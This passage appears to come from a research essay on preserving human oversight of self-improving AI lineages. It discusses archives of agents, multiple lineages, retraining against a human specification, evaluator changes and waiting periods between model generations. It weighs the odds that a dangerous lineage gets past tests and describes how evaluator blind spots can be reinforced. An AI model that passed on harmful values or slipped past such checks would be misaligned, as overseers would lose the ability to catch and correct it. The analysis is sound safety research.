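The main objection to relying on an archive is that it may contain no good alternative. Suppose 2% of a lineage's agents reliably report their mistakes, and the archive keeps 20 agents chosen for capability alone. If reporting mistakes has no effect on capability, there is a 67% chance that the archive contains no such agent. The chance is higher if reporting mistakes lowers test scores even slightly. Developers could reserve places for agents with different values, but only for values they know how to measure.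 And if the founder's training ruled out a trait, its descendants may never have had it.

Independent lineages can supply variety that a single archive lacks. An accident in one lineage needn't occur in another, and a difference between two lineages can alert developers to a trait they hadn't thought to test. Only one of Lenski's twelve bacterial populations evolved citrate use, so an experiment with a single population would probably have missed it. But each AI lineage needs its own computing budget, and lineages that share a base model, training data or graders can have the same faults.

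Running more lineages also raises the chance that at least one is harmful. If each has an independent 5% chance of becoming dangerous, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with ten lineages. If tests catch 90% of dangerous lineages before they can do damage, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5% with ten lineages, compared with 0.5% with one. Running many lineages is therefore a poor safeguard against a system that could do great harm by itself, even though it is a good one against getting stuck. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping most lineages small and isolated.

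### Starting again from people's choices

Training a new model from scratch removes what it would have inherited through the old weights, but not what the previous model passes on through examples or grades. It also requires a full training run, which can introduce accidents of its own.

Retraining the existing model is cheaper, and in experiments on political opinions by Liu and colleagues, it could remove an earlier leaning. But when they trained models on various mixtures of opinions, the training had a weaker effect on questions it hadn't covered. Retraining might therefore correct the values developers thought to include but leave related ones mostly unchanged.

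Reapplying a human-written specification in every generation should stop small errors from building up. Suppose training misses its target by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If each generation aims to copy its parent's values, the errors accumulate to a standard deviation of 0.10 after 25 generations. If each generation aims at the specification instead, the standard deviation stays at 0.02. This works only if training can overcome what the model inherits, and nobody has tested the method over many generations. It also requires examples and grades from people or unrelated models, which are expensive.

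The specification is itself an early choice, so reapplying it faithfully repeats any mistake in it. People need to be able to revise it, which means giving up some of the stability that makes it useful.

### Changing the evaluator

A new selection criterion can free a lineage from a local optimum, as relaxing the time limit did for the agents that planned and checked their work. Selection can then change the lineage without anyone directly removing its old values. The evidence for this comes mainly from biology. A new criterion can also select only among variants that already exist or that the lineage can still produce.

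Checking a new evaluator takes work. Developers could run it alongside the old one on the same agents for a few generations to see where the two disagree.

The new evaluator may also be worse than the old one. Gong and colleagues point out that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected can reinforce its blind spots. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that when a revised mechanism chooses future successors, developers must recheck any guarantees they had established for the old one. As a precaution, developers can keep a set of tests outside the loop and never select on them. These tests would provide a fixed standard for judging both the lineage and its evaluators, though they could have blind spots too.

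### Waiting between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period between model generations. A company that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models' capabilities. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version.

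Delaying a model's influence on its successor gives people time to test the model first. It also slows the feedback loop in which better models speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as one factor in how quickly self-improvement takes off.

Critics mostly objected that the wait was too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supported the idea but estimated that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), and found that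 a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) called the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström had earlier argued for stopping altogether.

Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible, that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Even a short wait delays a company's progress while competitors that don't wait continue. The rule also depends on what counts as "significantly greater". Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to 63%, so a company could make a large advance through steps that each seem too small to require a wait. In his estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

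These forecasts estimate how much a wait would delay powerful AI, not how well it would preserve people's options. A short wait could still be valuable if tests can find a bad trait in that time and the company is willing to discard the model. Fourteen days leaves little time for the experiments described here. Researchers could run several copies in parallel, but the main Darwin run took two weeks, so they would have no time to follow up on a worrying result.
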